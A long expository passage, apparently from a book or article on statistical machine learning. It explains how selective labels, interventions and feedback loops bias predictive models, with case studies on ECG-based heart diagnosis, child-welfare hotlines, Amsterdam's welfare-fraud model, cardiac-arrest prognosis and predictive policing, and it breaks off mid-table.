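In the lender example, the model gets the level of risk wrong. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that selection can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in blood flow to the heart muscle. It includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the muscle is short of blood but blood tests detect no damage. Doctors confirm the syndrome by catheterisation, which involves threading a tube into the heart's arteries and taking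 X-rays, and they reserve it for patients they suspect of having the syndrome. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others can occur with a normal ECG.

A model given only the ECG cannot detect a disease that doesn't show up on it. Such cases do more than add noise to the training data, because doctors find them through symptoms and blood tests that the model isn't given, and this changes which patients are in the data.

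Suppose a disease that is invisible on the trace affects 5 percent of patients, whatever their trace looks like. Of 1,000 patients with a benign trace, 50 have the disease. Doctors test 45 of them (90 percent) because of chest pain or a blood result, and 95 of the other 950 (10 percent). The disease is then present in 45 of the 140 tested patients (32 percent) and 5 of the 860 untested ones (0.6 percent). The odds of disease among tested patients are the overall odds, 1 to 19, multiplied by the ratio of the two testing rates, 90/10, which gives 9 to 19.

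An alarming trace is by itself reason enough to test. Suppose doctors test 80 percent of patients with such a trace, whether or not they have the invisible disease. The share with the disease then stays at 5 percent in both the tested and untested groups.

The example also includes the disease that does show on the trace. Among patients without the invisible disease, we assume that it affects 40 of the 950 with a benign trace and 190 of the 950 with an alarming one, and has no further influence on testing. The table counts patients with either disease.

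| Patients | Ill, benign trace | Ill, alarming trace |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Tested | 49 of 140 (35%) | 192 of 800 (24%) |
| Untested | 41 of 860 (5%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

Overall, patients with an alarming trace are more likely to have the disease. Among tested patients, though, those with a benign trace have the higher risk, because hardly anyone with a benign trace gets tested without some other strong reason. In this tested group, the invisible disease is 27 percentage points more common with a benign trace than with an alarming one, while the visible disease is 16 points more common with an alarming trace. The ranking reverses whenever the first gap is larger than the second. A model that learns the tested patients' risks perfectly will rank the untested patients backwards, with an AUROC of 0.31 (counting tied scores as half).

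Schubert and colleagues simulated testing that ranged from purely random to fully targeted, with 70 percent of ill patients having the invisible form. They calculated the tested patients' risks exactly, so no error came from fitting a model. As testing became more targeted, the AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 a little over halfway along the scale and reached 0.38 at the end. It fell below 0.5 only when selective testing was combined with invisible disease. With fully targeted testing, this happened once the invisible form made up about 35 to 40 percent of cases.

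The researchers tried the usual correction, weighting patients by their chance of being tested given the trace, but the AUROC stayed at 0.38. Weighting by the true testing probabilities, which also depended on clinical signs that only the doctor saw, raised it to 0.64. A model trained only on the visible form also reached 0.64 without weighting, but its probabilities were less accurate because it left out the invisible cases.

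### The evidence from heart patients

For real patients, the researchers used records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. They compared 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation within ten days with 65,854 visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They further trained three existing ECG models (ST-MEM, ECGFounder and ECGFlow) on the catheterised patients to predict whether doctors would insert a stent or perform bypass surgery.

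They also trained models on a second dataset, from Chongqing, China, in which all 18,909 patients had undergone catheterisation and the records show which form of the syndrome, if any, each patient had. This let them change the label while keeping the same kind of input. They then tested every model on the emergency patients.

Untested patients have no catheterisation result, so the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days, such as heart attacks, as the outcome for these patients. The table gives the AUROCs.

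| Training label | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | Heart event within 30 days, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (ST-MEM) | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Stent or bypass (ECGFounder) | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Stent or bypass (ECGFlow) | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Blocked artery | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.69 | 0.52 |
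| Unstable angina | 0.49 | 0.31 |

ST elevation is a characteristic change in the trace. The three models that did best on catheterised patients did worse than guessing on untested ones. The model trained on unstable angina did worst. Among the tenth of untested patients it scored lowest, 34.3 percent had a heart event, compared with 5.7 percent of the tenth it scored highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome gave high scores both to patients with signs of a heart attack and to those with unremarkable traces, so risk was high at both ends of its scale.

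The study's weak point is the outcome it used for untested patients, an event within 30 days. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a missed case of acute coronary syndrome may cause no event in that time, and that a patient may have an event for some other reason. They found much the same pattern with two other outcomes, death and events accompanied by a blood marker of heart damage, but neither is a direct measure of who had the syndrome. For the first three models, the fall from about 0.75 to about 0.4 also reflects a change in both the patients and the outcome.

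The Chongqing models allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers also tested them on heart events among catheterised patients. The unstable angina model already had an AUROC of 0.40 in that test, so moving to untested patients doesn't explain all of its failure. A plausible reason is that unstable angina is by definition not a heart attack, so a model for detecting it may give low scores to traces that suggest one. That would also explain why the model for heart attacks without ST elevation did well, although these attacks can occur with a normal trace. The simulation proves that selective testing can reverse a ranking. The hospital results are consistent with such a reversal, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation based on what each model detects.

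Schubert and colleagues advise developers to choose labels that can be detected from the model's inputs, or to add the missing inputs. They suggest that mammography may need the same care, because some breast cancers show up clearly on a mammogram and others hardly at all, and doctors find some of the hard-to-see cancers by other means. The drawback of choosing a detectable label is that it can leave out other conditions, as when an ECG model is trained to detect only blocked arteries and not unstable angina.

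### Filling the gaps with decisions on which experts agree

If experts never select a certain kind of case, they may know something about its likely outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* describes a way to use that knowledge in training. Developers first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. Where the predicted chance of selection is below a small threshold, such as 5 percent, they follow the experts' decision and record the outcome as "no". They then train the model of interest on the real outcomes plus these added labels, and can use weighting to correct for the remaining selection.

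This procedure addresses failures of positivity but not the lender's problem. The officer approved 60 percent of the identical applicants, so the procedure would add no labels for them. More generally, if a decision depends on information that isn't in the data, a well-calibrated model cannot predict that decision with near certainty, so the procedure won't add a label for that case.

The researchers tried the procedure on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. Only if they do can the data show whether the county removed the child from the home within two years. In the real data, few decisions not to investigate were predictable enough to qualify for the procedure, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed far more calls and were always right to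 do so. A model trained only on observed outcomes performed poorly on some of the dismissed calls, and the added labels fixed this, partly because the alteration guaranteed that the dismissals were correct.

Experts can also agree on something false, and averaging their judgments does not remove an error that most of them make on the same cases. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) took up this objection to the earlier work in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They first made the test for agreement stricter. Usually only one worker handles each call, so a predictable decision may reflect one person's habits. They therefore estimated how each prediction would change if a single worker's decisions counted slightly more, and accepted only cases where no one person or small group dominated the result.

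They then simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients needed priority, with outcomes recorded only for the patients the experts selected. The table compares the AUROC of two models, one trained only on observed outcomes and one that also learned from the experts' agreement.

| Simulated experts | Observed outcomes only | With experts' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on most patients, guessing on the rest | 0.78 | 0.85 |
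| Half of them reject every woman | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All of them reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All of them reject every woman | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Some of the improvement in the first three rows came from the choice of outcome rather than from missing outcomes. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but the simulated need for priority also covered patients who were older or in severe pain, which the experts took into account. In the last row, the method failed as the objection predicts, because the prejudice was unanimous. It withstood widespread prejudice as long as some women were still selected. But unanimous rejection is also the only situation in which the data contain no outcomes that could prove the experts wrong.

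De-Arteaga and colleagues say that records of decisions cannot show whether a shared belief is correct or mistaken. They suggest treating a large change in the rate at which the model selects each group, once the labels are added, as a warning sign. The change was much larger in the unanimous case than in the others, but a large change can also be correct, because groups may differ in what they need. Their test on the hotline data did not settle the matter, because they could check the results only for calls that workers had chosen to investigate. In those calls, adding the workers' agreement helped the model give priority to families who later received services. Whether to trust the experts on the remaining calls depends on what people know about the job. For example, doctors may have good evidence for never ordering a certain test for patients with certain symptoms, but a lender may have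 no evidence for never approving anyone from a certain district.

### Amsterdam's welfare applications

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model from selected records. The model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation, and the city tested it unusually thoroughly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the code and had the city run further tests. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the project's failure in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* and asked whether such programs can ever be fair.

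The city trained the model on past investigations, so only applications that staff had already found suspicious enough to investigate had labels. More than half of these training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas staff flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population. The labels were subject to mismeasurement as well as selection, because they depended on judgment and the city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation worthy" differently.

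The difference between the two populations affects what a score means. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If the scores were accurate probabilities in data where half the cases were positive, the evidence behind a score of 0.56 would imply a chance of about 9 percent in a population where 7 percent were positive, assuming the features were equally informative. The true share of positives is unknown, since 7 percent is only what staff flagged. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the cut-off was too low for real applications.

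The city first tried the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This exposed false alarms but could not show what the model had missed. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens. The city then reweighted the training cases by nationality, and most of the difference disappeared.

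In a live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November, and the tool is listed as out of use in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*.

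Nobody has shown how much of this was due to how the city selected its training cases. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have fixed the excess of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. A new cut-off or new weights could not have given the model any information about applications that no one had investigated.

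## Decisions that change the outcome being predicted

Amsterdam had no labels for the applications that nobody investigated. Other institutions record an accurate outcome for every case, but their own decisions changed those outcomes.

Suppose a service works with 200 families. Staff judge 100 of them to be at high risk and give each a support worker. Without this support, 40 of the 100 would have come to harm, but with it only 10 do. The other 100 families get no support, and 15 of them come to harm. A model trained on these records will predict a risk of 10 percent for families like the first 100 and 15 percent for families like the rest, and both figures will match the outcomes in held-out cases. If the service now moves its support workers to the group with the higher predicted risk, the first 100 families lose theirs and 40 of them come to harm. Even if support prevented all harm in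 the other group, the total would rise from 25 to 40.

Every family has a recorded outcome, but only under the decision that staff took, whereas selective labels leave some outcomes missing. Let Y⁰ be the outcome without support and Y¹ the outcome with it. The recorded outcome Y equals Y¹ for families with a support worker (D = 1) and Y⁰ for the others (D = 0). The model therefore compares one group's risk with support to the other group's risk without it. To decide who needs support, the service has to compare the two groups' risks without support, which are 40 percent and 15 percent.

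### Predicting what would happen without help

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, explain how to train and test a model for this purpose. Their counterfactual risk assessment estimates E[Y⁰ | X], the average outcome without intervention among people with the same recorded features. It needs three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision taken, and intervening in one case does not affect another.
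- Exchangeability: this is selection on observables again, with the decision unrelated to Y⁰ among people with the same X.
- Positivity: every kind of case had some chance of going without the intervention.

It follows that

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y⁰ | X, D = 0] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

where the first step uses exchangeability and the second uses consistency. A developer can then train the model only on people who received no intervention. This would not rescue the service with 200 families if the records mark out the high-risk families clearly. All of those families had a support worker, so positivity fails and nothing in the records points to the figure of 40 percent.

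Testing takes more work, because the untreated cases may not resemble the rest. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate of the average outcome without intervention:

(1/n) Σ [ ŝ₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ)) ]

Here ŝ₀ is the predicted risk without intervention and π̂ is the estimated chance of intervention. Suppose 100 families have the same record and staff investigate half of them. The model predicts that 20 percent would come to harm without an investigation, which is 10 of the 50 uninvestigated families, but 15 of them do. Each of these 50 families represents two of the original 100, so the 5 extra cases add 10 percentage points and the estimate becomes 30 percent. If the three assumptions hold, the method works as long as either the outcome model or the decision model is right. The same correction can be applied to error rates and other performance measures.

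In a simulation of 100,000 cases, the intervention cut everyone's risk by 90 percent. The average risk was 40 percent without intervention, but the recorded rate was 17 percent. An ordinary model scored better than the counterfactual one on recorded outcomes but worse on the true values of Y⁰, which the researchers knew because they had generated them. Giving the ordinary model the past decision as an extra feature did not solve the problem.

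### Screening calls about child maltreatment

Coston and colleagues then applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. The decision was whether to investigate, and the outcome was whether the hotline received another referral within six months. They could not train the model on whether the child was removed from the home, because that outcome is a selective label.

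The ordinary model again looked better when judged by recorded outcomes. The two models looked equally good when judged on uninvestigated calls alone. The counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust test, which also showed that the ordinary model underestimated risk, particularly in cases where an investigation had probably helped.

Nobody knows the true Y⁰ for the investigated families, so the researchers also compared the scores with what social workers did later. The county investigated about half of all calls. If it had investigated the same share but chosen the calls by the ordinary model's scores, it would have missed nearly half of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. With the counterfactual model's scores, it would have missed 27 percent. In predicting placement, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.48 and the counterfactual model 0.62.

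This is useful evidence, but it assumes that social workers judge risk well. If they tended to remove children unnecessarily, a model that matched their decisions would score well for repeating their mistakes. A new referral is also a proxy for harm, since somebody has to notice a problem and call. Exchangeability is more believable here than in many datasets because the records include the call workers' ratings of risk and danger. It would still fail if something a worker heard on the phone affected the decision but wasn't reflected in the records.

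Intervention effects can also mislead a fairness check. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring always works but clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged had tutoring and passed. Adjusting the model to remove this apparent bias can do harm. In the simulation, people who would have come to harm without help had an average score of 0.50 from the counterfactual model in both groups. A standard adjustment to equalise error rates on the recorded outcomes lowered the average to 0.42 in the group that had received more help and 0.36 in the group that had received less, so these people appeared to be at lower risk in the group that had been helped less.

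### Help, opportunities and loan terms

The outcome a model should predict depends on what the institution gives out. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish "selective intervention", where an organisation gives help to people at high risk, from "selective opportunity", where it grants something such as a loan or bail to people at low risk. A model for allocating help should predict what happens without the help, while a model for allocating loans should predict what happens if the applicant gets the loan. The bank's records show that outcome for the applicants it approved.

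That holds only if every loan is the same. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payment is about $313 at 8 percent interest and $392 at 24 percent. A borrower who can spare $350 a month will repay the loan at 8 percent and may default at 24 percent. If the lender charged 24 percent because of a high risk score, the score helped to cause the default that appears to confirm it. This is the opposite of the error in the family service, where help made risky families look safe. The lender needs to predict default under the terms it is considering, and records of loans on other terms may be a poor guide. The arithmetic does not show how often higher rates cause defaults, because borrowers charged more may also have been riskier to begin with.

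People at high risk without help won't necessarily benefit from it. The benefit depends on the difference between their outcomes without help (Y⁰) and with it (Y¹), so a service that wants to prevent the most harm needs to estimate both. Among the examples Liu and colleagues collected, an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested little or no effect on students' success, while a randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University found that it raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

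### Death after the withdrawal of life support

More than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after doctors or paramedics restart their hearts, and many are in a coma. If intensive care doctors think a patient will not wake up, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support and the patient dies. The hospital records the death correctly, but the record does not show whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

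*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors expect at best a very poor quality of life. They and his family decide to let him die. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. The prognosis is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that brings about the outcome it predicts. A model trained on such deaths can learn which patients doctors decided to let die, while its output is presented as a forecast of recovery.

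Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied how often the prognosis was in doubt, using one US hospital's register from 2010 to 2022. Half of the withdrawals of life support for poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, whereas a quarter of the patients who woke up and survived took more than 91 hours to wake. The researchers asked 38 international specialists to review 1,431 patients with uncertain outcomes, of whom 867 had died after such a withdrawal and 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included the second group because doctors may have held back some treatments without recording the decision.

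At least three specialists reviewed each patient's file, could ask questions, and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven categories, from no chance to more than 50 percent. In 63.8 percent of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1 percent or more, a level that earlier research had identified as relevant to treatment decisions. All of them did so in only 15.9 percent of cases. At least one specialist put the chance at 10 percent or more in 14.2 percent of cases. Elmer and colleagues do not conclude that the withdrawals were wrong, since a family may reasonably decline treatment that offers a small chance of recovery.

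### How the treatment of unknown outcomes changes predictions

A developer must decide how to handle these patients, and ordinary tests give little help. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained ten models of the same type on patients from one US hospital, handling the withdrawal cases differently in each. Their sample included 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after withdrawal. The table shows six of the models, and the last column gives the share of withdrawal patients whose predicted chance of recovery was 1 percent or less.

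| Treatment of withdrawal cases in training | AUROC, known outcomes | Predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the average expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the highest expert estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Add only cases where all experts said 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

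All ten models did almost equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 323 withdrawal patients (19.6 percent), at least one model predicted a chance of 1 percent or less while another predicted more than 10 percent. The models also ranked patients differently, so rescaling their scores would not remove the disagreement. The model that used the highest expert estimate gave one patient a chance of over 70 percent, while the model that copied similar patients gave the same patient under 5 percent. For another patient, the second model predicted the higher chance.

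The figure of 323 is the widest disagreement among ten models, some of which are hard to defend. Assuming that no patient whose treatment was withdrawn would have recovered means assuming that doctors were always right, in which case there is little reason to build the model. Leaving these patients out assumes that the data include every factor that affected both the decision to withdraw treatment and the chance of recovery, but doctors and families acted on information that the data lack. Even small choices matter, such as the researchers' decision to code each expert estimate at the top of its range. Two estimates of zero and one of "1 to 5 percent" then average 1.7 percent, which is above the threshold. Removing the weakest methods would narrow the disagreement, but the AUROC gives no basis for choosing among the rest.

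### Accuracy on known outcomes against agreement with experts

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting results separately for patients with known and unknown outcomes. They used the specialists' estimates for a slightly different selection of 2,497 patients. Of these, 1,068 had known outcomes, 726 of them good. The other 1,429 had unknown outcomes, 867 after withdrawal and 562 after organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Each of these 1,429 patients had 3 to 5 expert estimates.

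Their neural network minimises its error on the known outcomes plus λ times the squared difference between its predictions and the average expert estimates. With λ = 0, the expert estimates have no effect. A separate setting gives known poor outcomes more weight than good ones. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better).

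| Neural network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert estimates (λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use (λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use (λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

Using expert estimates hardly changes the AUROC but greatly changes the predicted probabilities. Without the estimates, the network's predictions for patients with indeterminate outcomes differ from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. With heavy use of them, the gap is about 5 points, but the Brier score is worse than the 0.22 a model would get by giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68 percent chance of recovery.

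Some loss of accuracy on the known outcomes may be appropriate. Suppose 100 patients have the same record. Doctors continue treatment for 40, of whom 20 recover, and withdraw it from the other 60, who experts estimate would each have had a 5 percent chance of recovery with continued treatment. If the experts are right, 23 of the 100 would have recovered with continued treatment, so 23 percent is the best prediction for the next such patient. On the 40 known outcomes, however, that prediction has a Brier score of 0.32, while a prediction of 50 percent scores 0.25 (lower is better). The 23 percent prediction scores worse because doctors continued treatment for the patients who were more likely to recover.

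The network that relied most on the experts probably underestimates the chance of recovery. It also gave low probabilities to patients who had recovered, and it lowered the scores of patients to whom every expert gave more than a 1 percent chance of recovery. This is partly because its training counted each known poor outcome 32 times as heavily as a good one, which lowers predictions regardless of what the experts think.

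### Do expert estimates bring the old judgment back?

The specialists trained in hospitals where patients died after withdrawal, so they rarely found out when a pessimistic prognosis was wrong. They also knew that the patients they were reviewing had died. Those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others, possibly because they shared its habits, though Elmer and colleagues note that outsiders may have been less sure. Averaging the estimates would not remove a mistake that the specialists shared with the treating doctors.

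Elmer and colleagues ran two checks. When specialists rated 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers typically stayed in the same category, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists the outcome. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50 percent, and none was below the 25 to 50 percent category. This shows that the specialists were not pessimistic about every patient, but the test was fairly easy because the files ran up to hospital discharge and may have shown the patients improving. The test also can't show whether a patient given a 1 percent chance of recovery really had a 1 percent chance or an 8 percent chance.

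Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose life support was not withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. No patient with two or more standard warning signs within 14 days, such as missing reflexes and a severely abnormal recording of brain activity, had a good outcome. Single signs were less reliable. Of the tested patients who later did well, 5 of 29 had no pupil or corneal reflexes in the first week.

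*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* likewise reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients whom one centre kept on life support despite poor findings. Both results suggest that experts are right to be pessimistic when several signs agree. However, the German study was small and excluded patients whose life support was withdrawn early. Those patients had signs at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly, but nobody knows how they would have done with continued treatment. The results also don't settle less clear cases, in which doctors sometimes limit treatment too. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found early limits on treatment in about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

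The objection is therefore strongest when developers treat low expert estimates as observed outcomes. It is harder to argue that high estimates merely reflect the original decision, because the specialists gave them despite knowing that the patient had died. High estimates still need some caution, since five of the seven answer categories were above 1 percent and specialists may have felt obliged to use the whole scale. Schoeffer and colleagues propose that a system could predict something other than recovery, such as whether experts would agree about a patient. Developers can check predictions of agreement against the specialists' actual answers, and a doctor who learns that specialists disagreed about similar patients has a reason to wait or ask for a second opinion.

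## Models whose decisions produce their next training data

In most of the examples so far, people made the decisions and a model learned from the records afterwards. Once a model guides the decisions, developers often retrain it on the results. This creates a feedback loop in which selection repeats over time. The model's output determines where the institution looks, and only what the institution finds there enters the next dataset. A mistake in the first model can then affect the data used to train and test the second.

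### One officer, two areas and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The officer discovers crime at the area's true rate, and for now residents report nothing. Ideally, the share of red balls would come to match A's share of crime.

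If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red and 400 black, the final share will almost certainly be within five points of 60 percent. In that case, the police will keep sending about 60 percent of patrols to A because of their old records, and the new records will seem to justify the split.

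Now suppose that a patrol visit to A has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 percent chance. With patrols evenly split, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. That sends more patrols to B, which then gains balls even faster. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of patrols approaches 100 percent, although B has 52 percent of the crime.

The proof concerns the long run, and the imbalance can take a very long time to develop. On average, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's, so an urn that starts evenly split is 90 percent black only after the number of red balls has grown about 3.5 billion times. Discarding old records makes this happen much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. The first neighbourhood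 should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share approached 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, and let w be the weight that the police give to reports, with 1 − w for the officer's discoveries. A's long-run share of patrols, x, then solves

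(1 − w)(b − a)x² − [(1 − w)(b − a) + w(a + b)]x + wa = 0

If the rates are 10 and 11 percent and the weights are equal, B ends up with 53.6 percent of patrols, close to the correct 52.4 percent. If reports get only a tenth of the weight, B ends up with 62.4 percent.

This assumes that residents of both areas report the same share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues dropped that assumption in simulations based on Bogotá, which Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Programs trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, regardless of how much crime there was.

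### Correcting the records before training

The urn model fails because it counts incidents without adjusting for how often the police patrolled each area. Ensign and colleagues correct this by randomly discarding some of the incidents the officer discovers, with a probability equal to the area's share of patrols. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10 percent of days in each. The raw records show 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Discarding each incident from A with a probability of 90 percent and each one from B with a probability of 10 percent leaves about 9 from each area.

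The same cancellation works for any split of patrols and any crime rates, so new balls enter the urn in proportion to crime. This cancellation has the same effect as inverse probability weighting. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the police should count all of them.

Because the correction changes only the input data, police could use it with a commercial program without seeing its code. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, which several US police forces used to forecast where crime would occur. The corrected forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the right split of patrols.

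The method needs some patrols in every area, because an area with no patrols has no discoveries to reweight. It also can't fix mismeasurement. If officers notice twice as many offences in one area as in another with the same amount of crime, the corrected urn will settle at two to one.

### The Oakland simulation

The best-known evidence of such a loop comes from Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*. To measure drug crime without relying on police data, they combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, and estimated the number of drug users in each square of a city grid. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

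They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug-crime records. The algorithm is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in each square by adding a background rate to a contribution from each past crime, which fades with time. For every day of 2011, they noted which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

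That result shows the model reproducing a pattern in old records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed these into the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the lower rate elsewhere kept growing.

The 20 percent was an assumption, and the news organisation The Markup (2021) noted that the study used no predictions from an actual deployment. Critics also objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live. That is right, but it means the result depends on how many more crimes officers record when they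 patrol more, which the study didn't measure.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a real deployment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day, drew the map, and the officers didn't know which.

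The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Police made more arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but more crimes were also reported there.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's days | Arrests per reported crime, analyst's days | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's days |
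|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

These counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in the racial mix of arrests. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests inside the boxes was 70 percent on the analyst's days and 76 percent on the algorithm's. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reanalysed the boxes using arrests per resident and reported a significant increase for Black people. But dividing a group's arrests by its population can't change the ratio between the algorithm's days and the analyst's, because the same people lived there on both. It mainly gives more weight to small groups, and the Foothill increase that Isaac emphasises was from 2 arrests to 9.

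The trial compared an algorithm with an analyst, so it can't show whether either led to fair arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say this, and add that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. The trial also didn't test the feedback loop in the Oakland simulation. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars using reported crimes, so arrests for other offences didn't feed back into it. And because algorithm days and analyst days were mixed in the same divisions, any effect of patrols on the crime records would probably have affected both sets of maps. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed in the published article that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

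The two studies are therefore compatible. A program trained on reported burglaries may do little over a few months to change who gets arrested, while one trained on drug crimes that officers discover could reinforce its own forecasts for years. Brantingham and colleagues themselves thought pessimism might be warranted if police used such a program for arrests or discretionary offences.

Older policing methods can also create feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback in both predictive policing and ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some simulations, the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depended on the city and its records.

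### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which using a model changes the data on which people later judge it. The paper calls a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model can still be wrong about the world.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple condition for reaching such a point. To apply it to policing, suppose residents of a district report 10 incidents a week whatever the police do. The police send patrols in proportion to the predicted number of incidents, and each predicted incident changes the number on file by β. The next prediction is then 10 + β × the last prediction. The table starts from a prediction of 10.

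| β | Successive predictions | Long run |
|---|---|---|
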